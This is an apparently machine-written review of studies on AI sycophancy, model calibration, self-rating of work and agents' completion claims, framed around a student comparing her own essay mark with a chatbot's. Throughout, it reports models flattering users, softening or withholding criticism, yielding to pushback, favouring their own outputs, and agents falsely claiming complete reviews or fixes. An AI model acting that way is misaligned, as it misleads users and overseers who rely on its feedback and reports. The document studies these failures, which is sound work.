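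The best-known public case of AI sycophancy is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update had made ChatGPT "overly eager to please", a phrase quoted in *LLMs in Coding and their Impact on the Commercial Software Engineering Landscape* (2025). The incentive to please users remained after the withdrawal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophancy increases people's trust in an AI, and warns that their positive ratings can make later models more sycophantic.

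### Telling the AI who wrote the work

To test feedback, Sharma and colleagues also asked AI models to comment on a piece of work, either with no further information or after the user said they liked it, disliked it, had written it or had not written it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated this test on GPT-5.4-mini with arguments, mathematical work and poems. They also tested the model with instructions to put accuracy before agreement. GPT-4o compared each comment with GPT-5.4-mini's neutral comment on the same work, in both orders, and picked the more positive one. The table shows how often the user's statement made the feedback more positive, excluding ties. A figure of 50% would mean no overall effect.

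| User's statement | Default model | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

By default, the model's feedback was more positive in about four cases out of five when users said they had written the work. Authorship is not evidence that an argument is sound, so this shift is unjustified unless the model was only being tactful. Feedback changed little when users said they had not written the work, which suggests that the model already treated work of unknown origin much like a stranger's.

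Stating an opinion had a stronger effect than claiming authorship. This fits *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), which found that users trigger sycophancy mainly by simply stating an opinion, and that their claimed expertise hardly matters.

These figures show the direction of the change but not its size. One kinder adjective counts as much as a rise from 14 to 17, so the student can't use them to work out how many of her marks were flattery. They also don't cover code or full-length essays. The closest test on essays may be *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), in which models gave feedback on 600 middle-school essays with varying descriptions of the student. The descriptions did not include the student's opinion of the essay.

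### The same story from a stranger and from the user

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives better figures on how much criticism disappears when models judge people's conduct. The study used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first commented on each post as a story about an unnamed narrator. Each model did this five times, with differently worded instructions, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then sent each model the same post as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 classified every reply by whether it implied that the person had done wrong.

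All seven models were gentler with the user than with the narrator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of the criticisms it had made of the narrator, GPT-5 withheld 40.6% and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. The models rarely became harsher. GPT-5 had cleared 57 narrators and criticised only two of them as users. Claude never became harsher, but it had cleared only 12 narrators.

Part of this gap may come from a difference in the prompts rather than from flattery. One version included an instruction to comment on the narrator's actions, but the user's version contained only the post. People may also keep quiet about who was wrong when a friend tells them a story without asking for a verdict. Replies that didn't say who was wrong counted as clearing the user, so the missing instruction could have raised the figures.

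Naveed and Fain avoided this problem by using 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing the same conflict from opposite sides. GPT-5.4-mini rated both people as not in the wrong in 24.6% of pairs. Some of those verdicts may be fair, since both people in a quarrel can behave reasonably, but a model that favored whoever was speaking would produce the same result.

Li and colleagues' findings on emotion are also more secure, because the study compared replies to the same user's post with and without information about the user's mood. Telling the models that the user had been lonely raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and distress raised it by 10.3 points. Joy had the smallest effect of the seven moods tested, at 7.8 points, so much of the increase seems to come from mentioning feelings at all.

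How a model learned about the user's mood also mattered. When users mentioned their distress in the chat, the share of criticism Claude withheld rose by 16 points. Claude's behavior changed little when the information came from a background description, as it might from a chatbot's memory.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions. Models rarely went from disagreeing with an opinion to endorsing it, but they often conceded part of it or stopped taking a position. When GPT-4o learned that the user had been angry, the share of its disagreements that it replaced with no position rose by 63 percentage points, based on only about 38 posts. Li and colleagues call this "evasive sycophancy". The equivalent for the history essay would be a warm reply about the topic that never says whether the essay is any good.

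The experiment covers conduct and opinions, so its results may not apply to graded work. It also has no expert judgements to compare the AI verdicts against. Claude condemned 94% of the narrators and Qwen 58%, so their independent verdicts can't all be right, and some of the softer replies may have been closer to what a sensible person would say.

### What happens to self-critical authors

When a user is self-critical, a chatbot can echo her criticism, reassure her, or give the rating it would have given blind.

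The best evidence for echoing is in the bottom row of the feedback table. After the user expressed dislike, GPT-5.4-mini's feedback became more negative in 97.8% of untied comparisons. Instructions to put accuracy first only reduced this to 92.9%, though they removed much of the extra praise for work the user liked. Almost any piece of work has faults, so a model that tends to agree with a critic will usually find some to mention.

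In that test, saying "I wrote" made feedback more positive and saying "I dislike" made it more negative, but no condition combined the two, as a student does by saying "I wrote this and it's terrible." The dislike effect was more consistent, so the AI may be more likely to echo the student's criticism, but this is a guess.

Language models may also reassure self-critical authors, because they learn from human conversation, where friends usually contradict self-deprecating remarks. Li and colleagues' results suggest similar reassurance for a student who sounds upset, although they varied the student's general mood, not her opinion of what she had done.

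*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examines nearly 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6 to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Each way of reframing the situation, such as offering another interpretation, appeared in 68% to 85% of replies, while each way of endorsing the user's view appeared in 19% to 40%. Telling the model to reply as a close friend increased endorsement and reduced reframing, and telling it to reply as a therapist did the opposite. If self-criticism works similarly, a chatbot acting as a supportive friend may be more likely to agree with a user who calls their own essay hopeless. In this study, however, the model mostly endorsed users' views about events and other people.

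Most research on sycophancy treats it as too much praise. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also includes validating a user's "diminished" beliefs about herself, which would cover a chatbot that wrongly agrees that the student is bad at history. But the paper's category for people's work covers only insufficiently critical praise, so a chatbot that wrongly agrees that her essay is poor doesn't clearly fit any category.

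Few experiments seem to have varied authors' opinions of their own work in both directions and reported the change in marks. One could take essays that examiners had already marked and submit each in three new chats, once blind, once as a proud author and once as a self-critical one. If the blind marks averaged 14, averages of 16 for proud authors and 12 for self-critical ones would show that the model's marks followed the authors' opinions. An average of 16 for both would mean that the model gave higher marks whenever the author was the one asking.

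### When a change of verdict is justified

Self-ratings correlate with expert marks, though weakly, so a sensible rater who hears that a student thinks her essay is poor should become slightly less confident that it is good. A chatbot that lowers its mark after hearing the student's opinion is therefore not necessarily being sycophantic.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If X is the claim that the essay deserves at least 12 and E is the student's remark that it is poor, then

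P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose a blind reading makes it 70% likely that an essay deserves 12 or more. Suppose also that 40% of students whose essays deserve 12 or more call them poor, compared with 60% of other students. If the student calls this essay poor, the probability should fall to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%. A model that drops to 30% has given the remark far too much weight.

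The feedback test can't distinguish between these two cases. A perfectly rational model might give slightly more negative feedback every time a user expressed dislike, and it would score close to 0%, much as GPT-5.4-mini did. The test is better evidence of sycophancy when the user only claims authorship.

*BASIL* deals with this problem by asking models for probabilities in three conditions. The neutral condition gives the model a case and some evidence. The third-party condition adds that a named person believes a certain outcome will happen, and the user condition replaces that name with "I". Anyone's opinion may carry information, so *BASIL* treats the shift in probability from the neutral to the third-party condition as a mixture of information and social influence. Its cleanest measure of sycophancy is the further shift from the third-party to the user condition.

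It measures both shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which keeps very small probabilities from distorting the results:

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Extra shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral (7B) | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

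Starting from 50%, an extra shift of 1.16 would take a model to 76%, while one of 0.07 would take it only to 52%. GPT-4o mini changed its estimates noticeably, but most of the change also occurred when the opinion was attributed to a third party, so a test without that condition would have made the model look much more sycophantic. The tasks were predicting how conversations end and judging whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable, so the size of these shifts may not carry over to marks.

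*BASIL* also compares each model's estimate with the one Bayes' rule implies. The model estimates how likely the outcome is before the evidence, and how likely the evidence is if the outcome does or doesn't occur. These numbers determine the probability it should assign after the evidence, and the gap between that probability and its actual estimate is its Bayesian error. The calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so any shift the opinion causes either increases the error or reduces it by luck.

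Sycophancy usually increased a model's error when the model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence. When it had reacted too weakly, the user's opinion generally moved it closer to the right figure by accident. Something similar could happen with essays. Every model in Sunkavalli's audit scored the American essays too low when marking blind, so adding a few marks to flatter the author could bring a model's score closer to the examiner's.

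The third-party comparison depends on the user's opinion being worth about as much as the named person's, which is reasonable for a stranger's conversation but harder to assume for the user's own work. A student may know things about her essay that no reader does, such as that she never finished the book it discusses. She may also be too hard on herself. Her opinion could therefore deserve more or less weight than a classmate's, depending on how well self-ratings predict examiners' marks.

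### Arguing with the mark

Users can also give their opinion after seeing the rating. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how eight models respond to disagreement. The models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, and when two disagreed, the researchers showed one of them the other's answer. They either presented it as a user's objection or showed the model both answers side by side and asked it to pick the more accurate one.

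Models adopted a rival answer more often when it came from a user. They also accepted an objection more often when it included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual objections such as "I think the answer is C" swayed them more than formal critiques did, despite offering little or no argument. A student who replies "Are you sure? I think it deserves more" may therefore get a higher mark without giving the chatbot a reason to raise it.

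Timing seems to matter too. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fanous and colleagues in which models agreed more often when the user's view was in the first question than when the user objected afterwards. If that applies to marks, "this is probably terrible" lowers the mark more when the author writes it in the first message than when they write it after seeing the mark.

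A model is sometimes right to change its answer when someone objects. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, about half of the models' original answers were wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models have to answer before they can finish reasoning, correcting a mistake and giving in to pressure behave like one general tendency to change the answer. When models have enough room to reason, the two become distinct, and corrections become the larger effect. A test that cuts replies short could therefore make objections look more harmful than they are.

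A model's tendency to abandon correct answers is also a poor predictor of how generously it treats users' work. Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy. Under repeated pressure, only 8.7% of its final answers were right, compared with 59.6% for the default model. Yet it was no more likely than the default model to give more positive feedback on work the user liked (90.4% against 94.7%).

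### Long conversations and memory

Most tests start with an empty chat, but the student may have been talking to her chatbot for months. Jain and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which they sent it an average of about 90 messages each. They then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without this history, and measured how often the replies avoided saying that the person had done anything wrong.

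A short profile of the user, like the ones chatbots keep as memories, increased this agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversation history raised that model's agreement by 25%. Neither significantly changed GPT-5.1's agreement.

Some models became more agreeable even after artificial conversations unrelated to the user. The increase was 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini. Knowledge of the user can't explain this, so a long chat may itself make some models more agreeable. This could be related to the higher marks Kay and colleagues saw when ChatGPT marked 50 essays in one chat, though those essays weren't the user's.

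### What users like and what experts rate well

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined GPT-4's feedback on a statistics mock exam that 70 students took in Munich. The researchers classified 276 pieces of feedback in detail, and 68% contained praise or another personal remark such as "Well done!" Some of the praise went to answers that weren't fully correct. One student who had missed part of a question received "Good work", followed by a reminder that an answer must address every part.

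The praise in GPT-4's feedback is weak evidence of sycophancy. The system's instructions required "positive, motivating language", and students with no points received far less praise than those with full points. In 90% of cases, the feedback also included whether the answer was correct, though a student who skimmed it might remember only the praise.

More seriously, about 7% of the 2,389 pieces of feedback contained an error, most often when the student's answer was wrong. Still, 93% of students who answered a survey found the feedback useful. Beginners are poorly equipped to notice when a confident explanation is wrong, so their approval doesn't show that the feedback was accurate.

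Chi and colleagues measured a similar blind spot directly. When two clinically trained raters agreed that a reply endorsed the user's view, a majority of the public raters noticed the endorsement in only 60% of cases. The public raters also found the friend and therapist versions about equally helpful, although the two versions responded to users' views in opposite ways.

Users can prefer the less reliable AI. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss political topics with different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, people gave the default version 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the accuracy-first version. The instructions for the accuracy-first version changed its manner as well as its honesty, so people may have disliked the manner more than the honesty.

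It is less clear that flattery makes people's work worse. In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two short emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. GPT-5.6 Sol then marked the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had given the feedback. Average improvements were between 0.24 and 0.34 points, and the final emails did not differ significantly in quality. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words, while those who used a mildly sycophantic one added about 7. The emails were easy to write and the marker was another AI, so a long essay might show a difference that this experiment could not.

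Flattery can also hurt once people recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, describes users who lost motivation and began to doubt their work after realising that their confidence came from flattery. Others, including people who were struggling emotionally, valued the validation.

### Whether models now overcorrect

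Training a model to resist flattery may also make it ignore good objections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had got wrong. A simulated user offered the right answer but added "I am not sure". Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. A method that rewarded better reasoning did less damage, with acceptance rates of 64.8% to 79.6%.

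Yielding to empty pressure and responding to real evidence may be hard to separate inside a model. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that both depend partly on the same components, so reducing one often reduces the other. The overlap varied between models and tasks.

Success on one measure can also hide a change in another. *BASIL* includes an attempt to train the smallest Llama model to follow Bayes' rule. The model largely stopped favouring the user, with the extra shift for a user's opinion falling from 1.16 to 0.12. But it became much more responsive to other people, with the shift for a third party's opinion rising from about zero to 0.66.

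These experiments measure how stubbornly models stick to answers and probabilities, not how harshly they judge people's work. A model could refuse every request to change a mark that was too generous to begin with. GPT-5.4-mini's feedback in 2026 still favoured work the user claimed to have written, and the AI raters in Kiuchi and colleagues' counselling study were too lenient even when blind. Neither result suggests that chatbots in general have become too harsh, though a particular model could still be. The student could face the opposite problem from flattery if her chatbot kept to a low mark after she pointed out that it had overlooked a page of her essay.

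## How accurately AI models rate their own work

Suppose the student lets the chatbot write the last part of her essay. She then asks how sure it is that the treaty date it gave is right, what mark it would give its own paragraphs, and whether it read all six articles she uploaded.

A model can rate its own work by stating the probability that an answer is correct, giving a quality score, or claiming to have finished a task, and each kind of rating takes different evidence to check. Checking a stated probability takes many answers that someone can mark right or wrong. Checking a quality score takes an expert's assessment, as it does for a person's essay. Checking a claim to have finished a task takes a record of what the model did, such as a log of the files it opened. A model produces all three ratings the way it produces any other text, so nothing guarantees that they match the facts or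 each other.

### Measuring confidence

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. Researchers also use two methods that don't depend on the model's stated probability. Token probability is the probability the model calculated for the word it answered with, such as "yes". For self-consistency, researchers ask the same question several times and measure the share of replies that match the majority, so four matching replies out of five give a confidence of 0.8.

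The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared gap between each stated probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

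Brier score = Σ(p − o)² / n

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 90%, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 30 of those are right. Then

ECE = 0.5 × |.80 − .90| + 0.5 × |.60 − .60| = .05

Brier score = (40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) / 100 = .205

Now suppose the model had given all 100 answers a confidence of 70%. Since 70 of them are right, the calibration error falls to zero. But the student can no longer use the model's confidence to decide which answers to look up, because it is the same for every answer. Despite this, the Brier score gets only slightly worse, rising from .205 to .21.

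A third measure, the AUC (area under the curve), shows the difference. It is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. In the original example, 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 800 of them and ties in 1,000, which gives an AUC of .62. When every answer gets 70% confidence, all the pairs are ties and the AUC is .5, the same as guessing.

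Conversely, a model can be badly overconfident and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one would have a calibration error of .29 but an AUC of 1, and anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out every mistake. The same distinction between level and order applies to marks.

### Confidence in answers and in grades

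*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) measured P(IK), the "probability that I know", and found that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. This made it reasonable to hope that a model could also flag its own doubtful grades.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models. The models decided whether students' answers to chemistry, general science and electronics questions met a criterion, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with the other two methods, using five replies per answer for self-consistency. The AUC ranges below cover averages for small and large models on each of the three sets of answers.

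| Method | Average ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | .166 | .57 to .64 |
| Self-consistency | .229 | .54 to .58 |
| Token probability | .235 | .56 to .66 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, although it needs only one reply. On two of the three sets, however, token probability from the larger models was slightly better at separating right grades from wrong ones, and so more useful for finding mistakes.

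All three methods produced mostly high confidence scores. For self-consistency, the five replies were unanimous 89.5% of the time, and the method treats unanimous replies as certain even when they all repeat the same mistake. Average confidence was about .97, while the majority grades were right about 74% of the time, so overconfidence accounts for nearly all of the .229.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that asking for confidence is a practical way to identify reliable grades. If a teacher wanted to accept automatic grades without checking them, and needed at least 90% of the accepted grades to be right, she could use the larger models' stated confidence to accept an average of 31% of the general science grades, 17% of the electronics grades and 4% of the chemistry grades.

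Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, got better results by adding information from outside the model. They used one of the same models, gpt-oss-20b, to grade short science answers. Its stated confidence identified correct grades better than chance but was too high in the middle of the scale.

The researchers then grouped answers with similar meanings and looked at how human markers had graded each group. A new answer was probably easy to grade if the markers had accepted every answer in the matching group, and ambiguous if they had accepted half. A small statistical program combined this measure with all three kinds of confidence and the answer's length into a single confidence score. Without this program, 70.4% of the model's grades were right. After the researchers set aside the 40% of grades with the lowest scores, about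 90% of the rest were right.

That is a large gain, but it doesn't show that the model could detect its own errors. The program learned from about 450 human-graded answers and estimated whether the student's answer was correct, so it was partly grading the answers itself.

A model's confidence in a grade only slightly predicts whether the grade is right, with an AUC of about .6, close to the 62% for people who answered logic questions with ChatGPT. If the student asks her chatbot how sure it is of the 17, it will probably give a high figure whether or not the mark is accurate. Both studies used yes-or-no grades and open-weight models, so a larger commercial model marking an essay out of 20 might do better or worse.

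### Confidence in finished work

A longer piece of work gives a model more chances to go wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), three models tried to fix 100 software problems. They worked as agents, taking many steps and using tools such as file search. Automated tests showed whether each fix worked. A separate run of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reading the finished fix, or after reading it with instructions to look for bugs.

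| Model | Problems solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates made after the work were between 34 and 55 points too high. They also barely distinguished good fixes from bad ones, with AUCs of .51 to .58. The estimates made before the work had slightly higher AUCs for all three models (.53 to .64), although the models had less information at that stage. These differences could be due to chance, since there were only 100 problems. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the model from how hard the problem was. In one case, the early estimate was 45% because the task required exact names that the model couldn't look up. The model raised its estimate to 82% after reading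 a tidy fix that turned out to fail.

Estimates can have a low calibration error and still be poor at separating successful fixes from failed ones. The researchers recalibrated GPT's estimates by fitting a curve that converted them into the corresponding success rates. This cut the calibration error from .42 to .01, but the AUC was still .58 because the curve changed the level of the estimates and kept their order. The recalibrated estimates would presumably be close to 35% for nearly every fix, which is accurate on average but little help in choosing which fix to check.

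Harsher self-ratings weren't necessarily more accurate either. Asking GPT to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 11 points for fixes that worked and 12 for fixes that failed, so the new estimates were hardly better at separating the two. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points for failed fixes and 5 for working ones, and Claude by 16 and 8. This suggests that they found some real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

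The researchers also asked for estimates while the work was in progress. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through, which was overconfident, to 17% at the three-quarter mark, which was below its true success rate. The estimates fell by more when the work succeeded (46 points on average) than when it failed (38 points), so Claude had become more pessimistic without getting better at recognising failure.

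### How models score their own writing

Quality scores are harder to check than software because checking them requires experts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models explain why some kinds of business, from supermarkets to telemarketers, are riskier than others for a payment network. Each model scored all five explanations out of 10, repeating the process ten times. Then 26 payments industry experts scored the same explanations without knowing which model wrote each one. The averages from the other models in this table are calculated from the reported differences.

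| Author | Experts' score | Other four models' score | Own score | Own score minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 9.39 | 9.08 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 9.13 | 8.80 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 8.57 | 9.34 | +1.14 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 8.37 | 9.08 | +1.03 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.31 | 8.52 | +0.79 |

GPT-5.1's rating of its own explanation almost exactly matched the experts' rating and was the most accurate self-rating in the study. The other models were too generous, rating the explanation 0.33 higher than GPT-5.1 did. Using their ratings as the reference would make GPT-5.1 look self-critical, and adjusting its self-rating to match theirs would make it less accurate.

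Part of the overrating was general leniency. The other models also scored Gemini's explanation 0.37 higher than the experts did, and Gemini scored it 0.77 higher still. Gemini and Grok tended to give other models generous scores too, so even the extra 0.77 may not be favouritism.

Hiding the authors' names reduced the gaps between the scores models gave their own work and the scores their peers gave it by about a quarter on average, but no gap changed direction. The names therefore explain at most some of the bias. A model might still recognise its own style, or it might write in the way it rates highly and so favour its own text without recognising it. Wang and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

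They also compare the results to the Dunning–Kruger effect, since the models with weaker explanations overrated themselves most. But regression to the mean could produce this pattern, as it can in people, because the five self-scores correlate at only about .27 with the experts' scores.

Five explanations on one topic are too few to show how accurately any model usually rates itself. The experts' average for GPT-5.1 also has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so the match to within 0.01 was partly luck. The errors of more than a full point for Gemini and Grok are too large to explain that way.

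### Ranking their own answers

Someone choosing between AI systems may care more about how they rank than what they score. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised medical AI tool, in June 2026. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered them. Then 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialties on five criteria, including accuracy and clinical usefulness, without knowing which system had written which. The three general-purpose models also judged the same pairs blind.

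The researchers compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs, so the five criteria give 30 pairs in total. If there were no ties, the average taus imply these counts:

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the doctors' order |
|---|---|---|
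| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | .267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three models combined | −.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −.200 | 12 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than chance at judging its own answers. The doctors ranked them last on all five criteria, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured them, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness.

Self-preference can't fully explain the negative tau. If GPT-5.5 had only moved itself from last place to first and otherwise agreed with the doctors, its tau would have been 0, so it must also have disagreed with them about the other systems. Some of those disagreements may mean little, because the doctors rated Claude and Gemini almost equally for accuracy.

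Length may also have contributed. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and the doctors tended to prefer longer answers, at least for accuracy and completeness. If GPT-5.5 is biased towards concise answers, it would favour its own even without a bias towards its own work. Feng and colleagues didn't test this.

The doctors' ratings are an imperfect reference. Doctors who compared the same two answers agreed only modestly, with weighted kappas of .23 to .38 on four criteria and .09 on how easy the answers were to verify. OpenEvidence also recruited and paid the doctors, and only 149 of the 12,000 it contacted finished the survey. The researchers were independent of the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Any recruitment bias would mainly favour OpenEvidence, which came first, and doesn't obviously explain why GPT-5.5 came last.

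GPT-5.1's accurate score in the payments study and GPT-5.5's poor ranking in the medical one are compatible, because the studies used different model versions, tasks and measures. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a model that was realistic about its own work once will be realistic again.

Self-preference explains little of the overconfidence about software. In a small test with 25 problems, GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own fixes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's fixes 51%. Some of that gap was justified, because GPT solved more problems than Gemini over the full set of 100. Gemini rated GPT's fixes higher than its own, at 91% and 72%. Both models were overconfident about their own fixes and each other's.

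### Claims to have finished the job

Agents should find it easiest to rate whether they have finished a task, because the evidence is in their own records. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code for a payment service. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

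Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In these incomplete runs, 52.8% of the final reports claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap and 19.6% disclosed it. The figures for the commercial models were:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Of these: claimed complete | Left gap unmentioned | Disclosed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
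| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its figures come from only 40 runs. Grok rarely made a false claim but usually left out what it had missed, which gives the user much the same impression as a false claim would.

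The researchers had also planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these faults, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed 77%, but their reports were accurate and would have given a user good reason to check.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues designed demanding tasks after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, also classified the reports. It had the list of unopened files, so its main task was to decide what each report had claimed.

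Training may encourage such claims for much the same reason that it encourages flattery. If the people or programs that reward a model see only its final report, a confident account of unfinished work can be rewarded more than an honest one. OpenAI has blamed this kind of grading for false claims that an earlier model, o3, made about its own actions. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

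Reports in ordinary use have similar problems. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. A report can contain many claims, so the share of claims that are false or unsupported is lower.

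Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Since models sometimes give in to objections that are wrong, the researchers checked these claims against the records too. About 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database by adding code to create the missing tables, but the code skipped every instruction because each one began with a comment. The user found out when the same errors came back.

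If the student asked her chatbot whether it had read all six articles, its answer would be weak evidence. She would learn more by asking it about something on the last page of each article.

### How wording changes a self-report

A model's self-report can also change when its work hasn't. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task, in which a program rejected everything they submitted and gave a new reason each time. With every action, the models had to rate their "strain" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings as outputs to compare and doesn't assume that the models feel anything.

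The models could also use a tool that was described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state but did nothing to help with the task. After using it, they lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tool that only checked the system's status had a smaller effect on all four models.

The description mattered more than the tool's reply. When the researcher kept the soothing description but made the reply neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points. Two of the four models still showed the effect when told to ignore such language and report only on the task's progress.

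The models chose when to use the tool, which was described as something to use when strain was high. Some ratings might therefore have fallen without the tool, because unusually high scores tend to be followed by lower ones. This tendency is less likely to explain why the effect was larger with a soothing description than with a neutral one.

Szeider suggests that the ratings may not reflect anything inside the model, or that they may accurately reflect an internal state that the description had changed. Either way, they were a poor guide to how the task was going, since every submission failed. Szeider didn't ask the models to rate the quality of their work, so it is unknown whether telling a chatbot that its paragraphs had been through a "quality check" would raise the mark it gave them.

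## Studies that compare self-ratings and AI ratings on the same work

The student gave her work 11 and a chatbot gave it 17. The most useful evidence for her would come from other students who rated their own work, had an AI rate it too, and then got marks from experts. Many studies compare either self-ratings or AI ratings with expert marks, but very few compare both, and small details of the design can decide which rater matches the experts more closely.

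### What a fair comparison needs

The student and the AI should judge the same evidence, which is hard to arrange. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, physicians scored students' clinical exams from video recordings and patient notes, while ChatGPT-4 had only transcripts and notes. ChatGPT-4 still scored the physical examinations, though a transcript records little of them, and gave higher scores than the physicians did. Students rating themselves would have relied on their memory of the whole encounter, which neither the physicians nor ChatGPT-4 had.

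Both raters also need the same rubric and scale. If the AI has the examiner's rubric and the student has never seen it, the study mostly measures how useful the rubric is. Giving the rubric to neither would also be fair, and closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot to rate their work at home.

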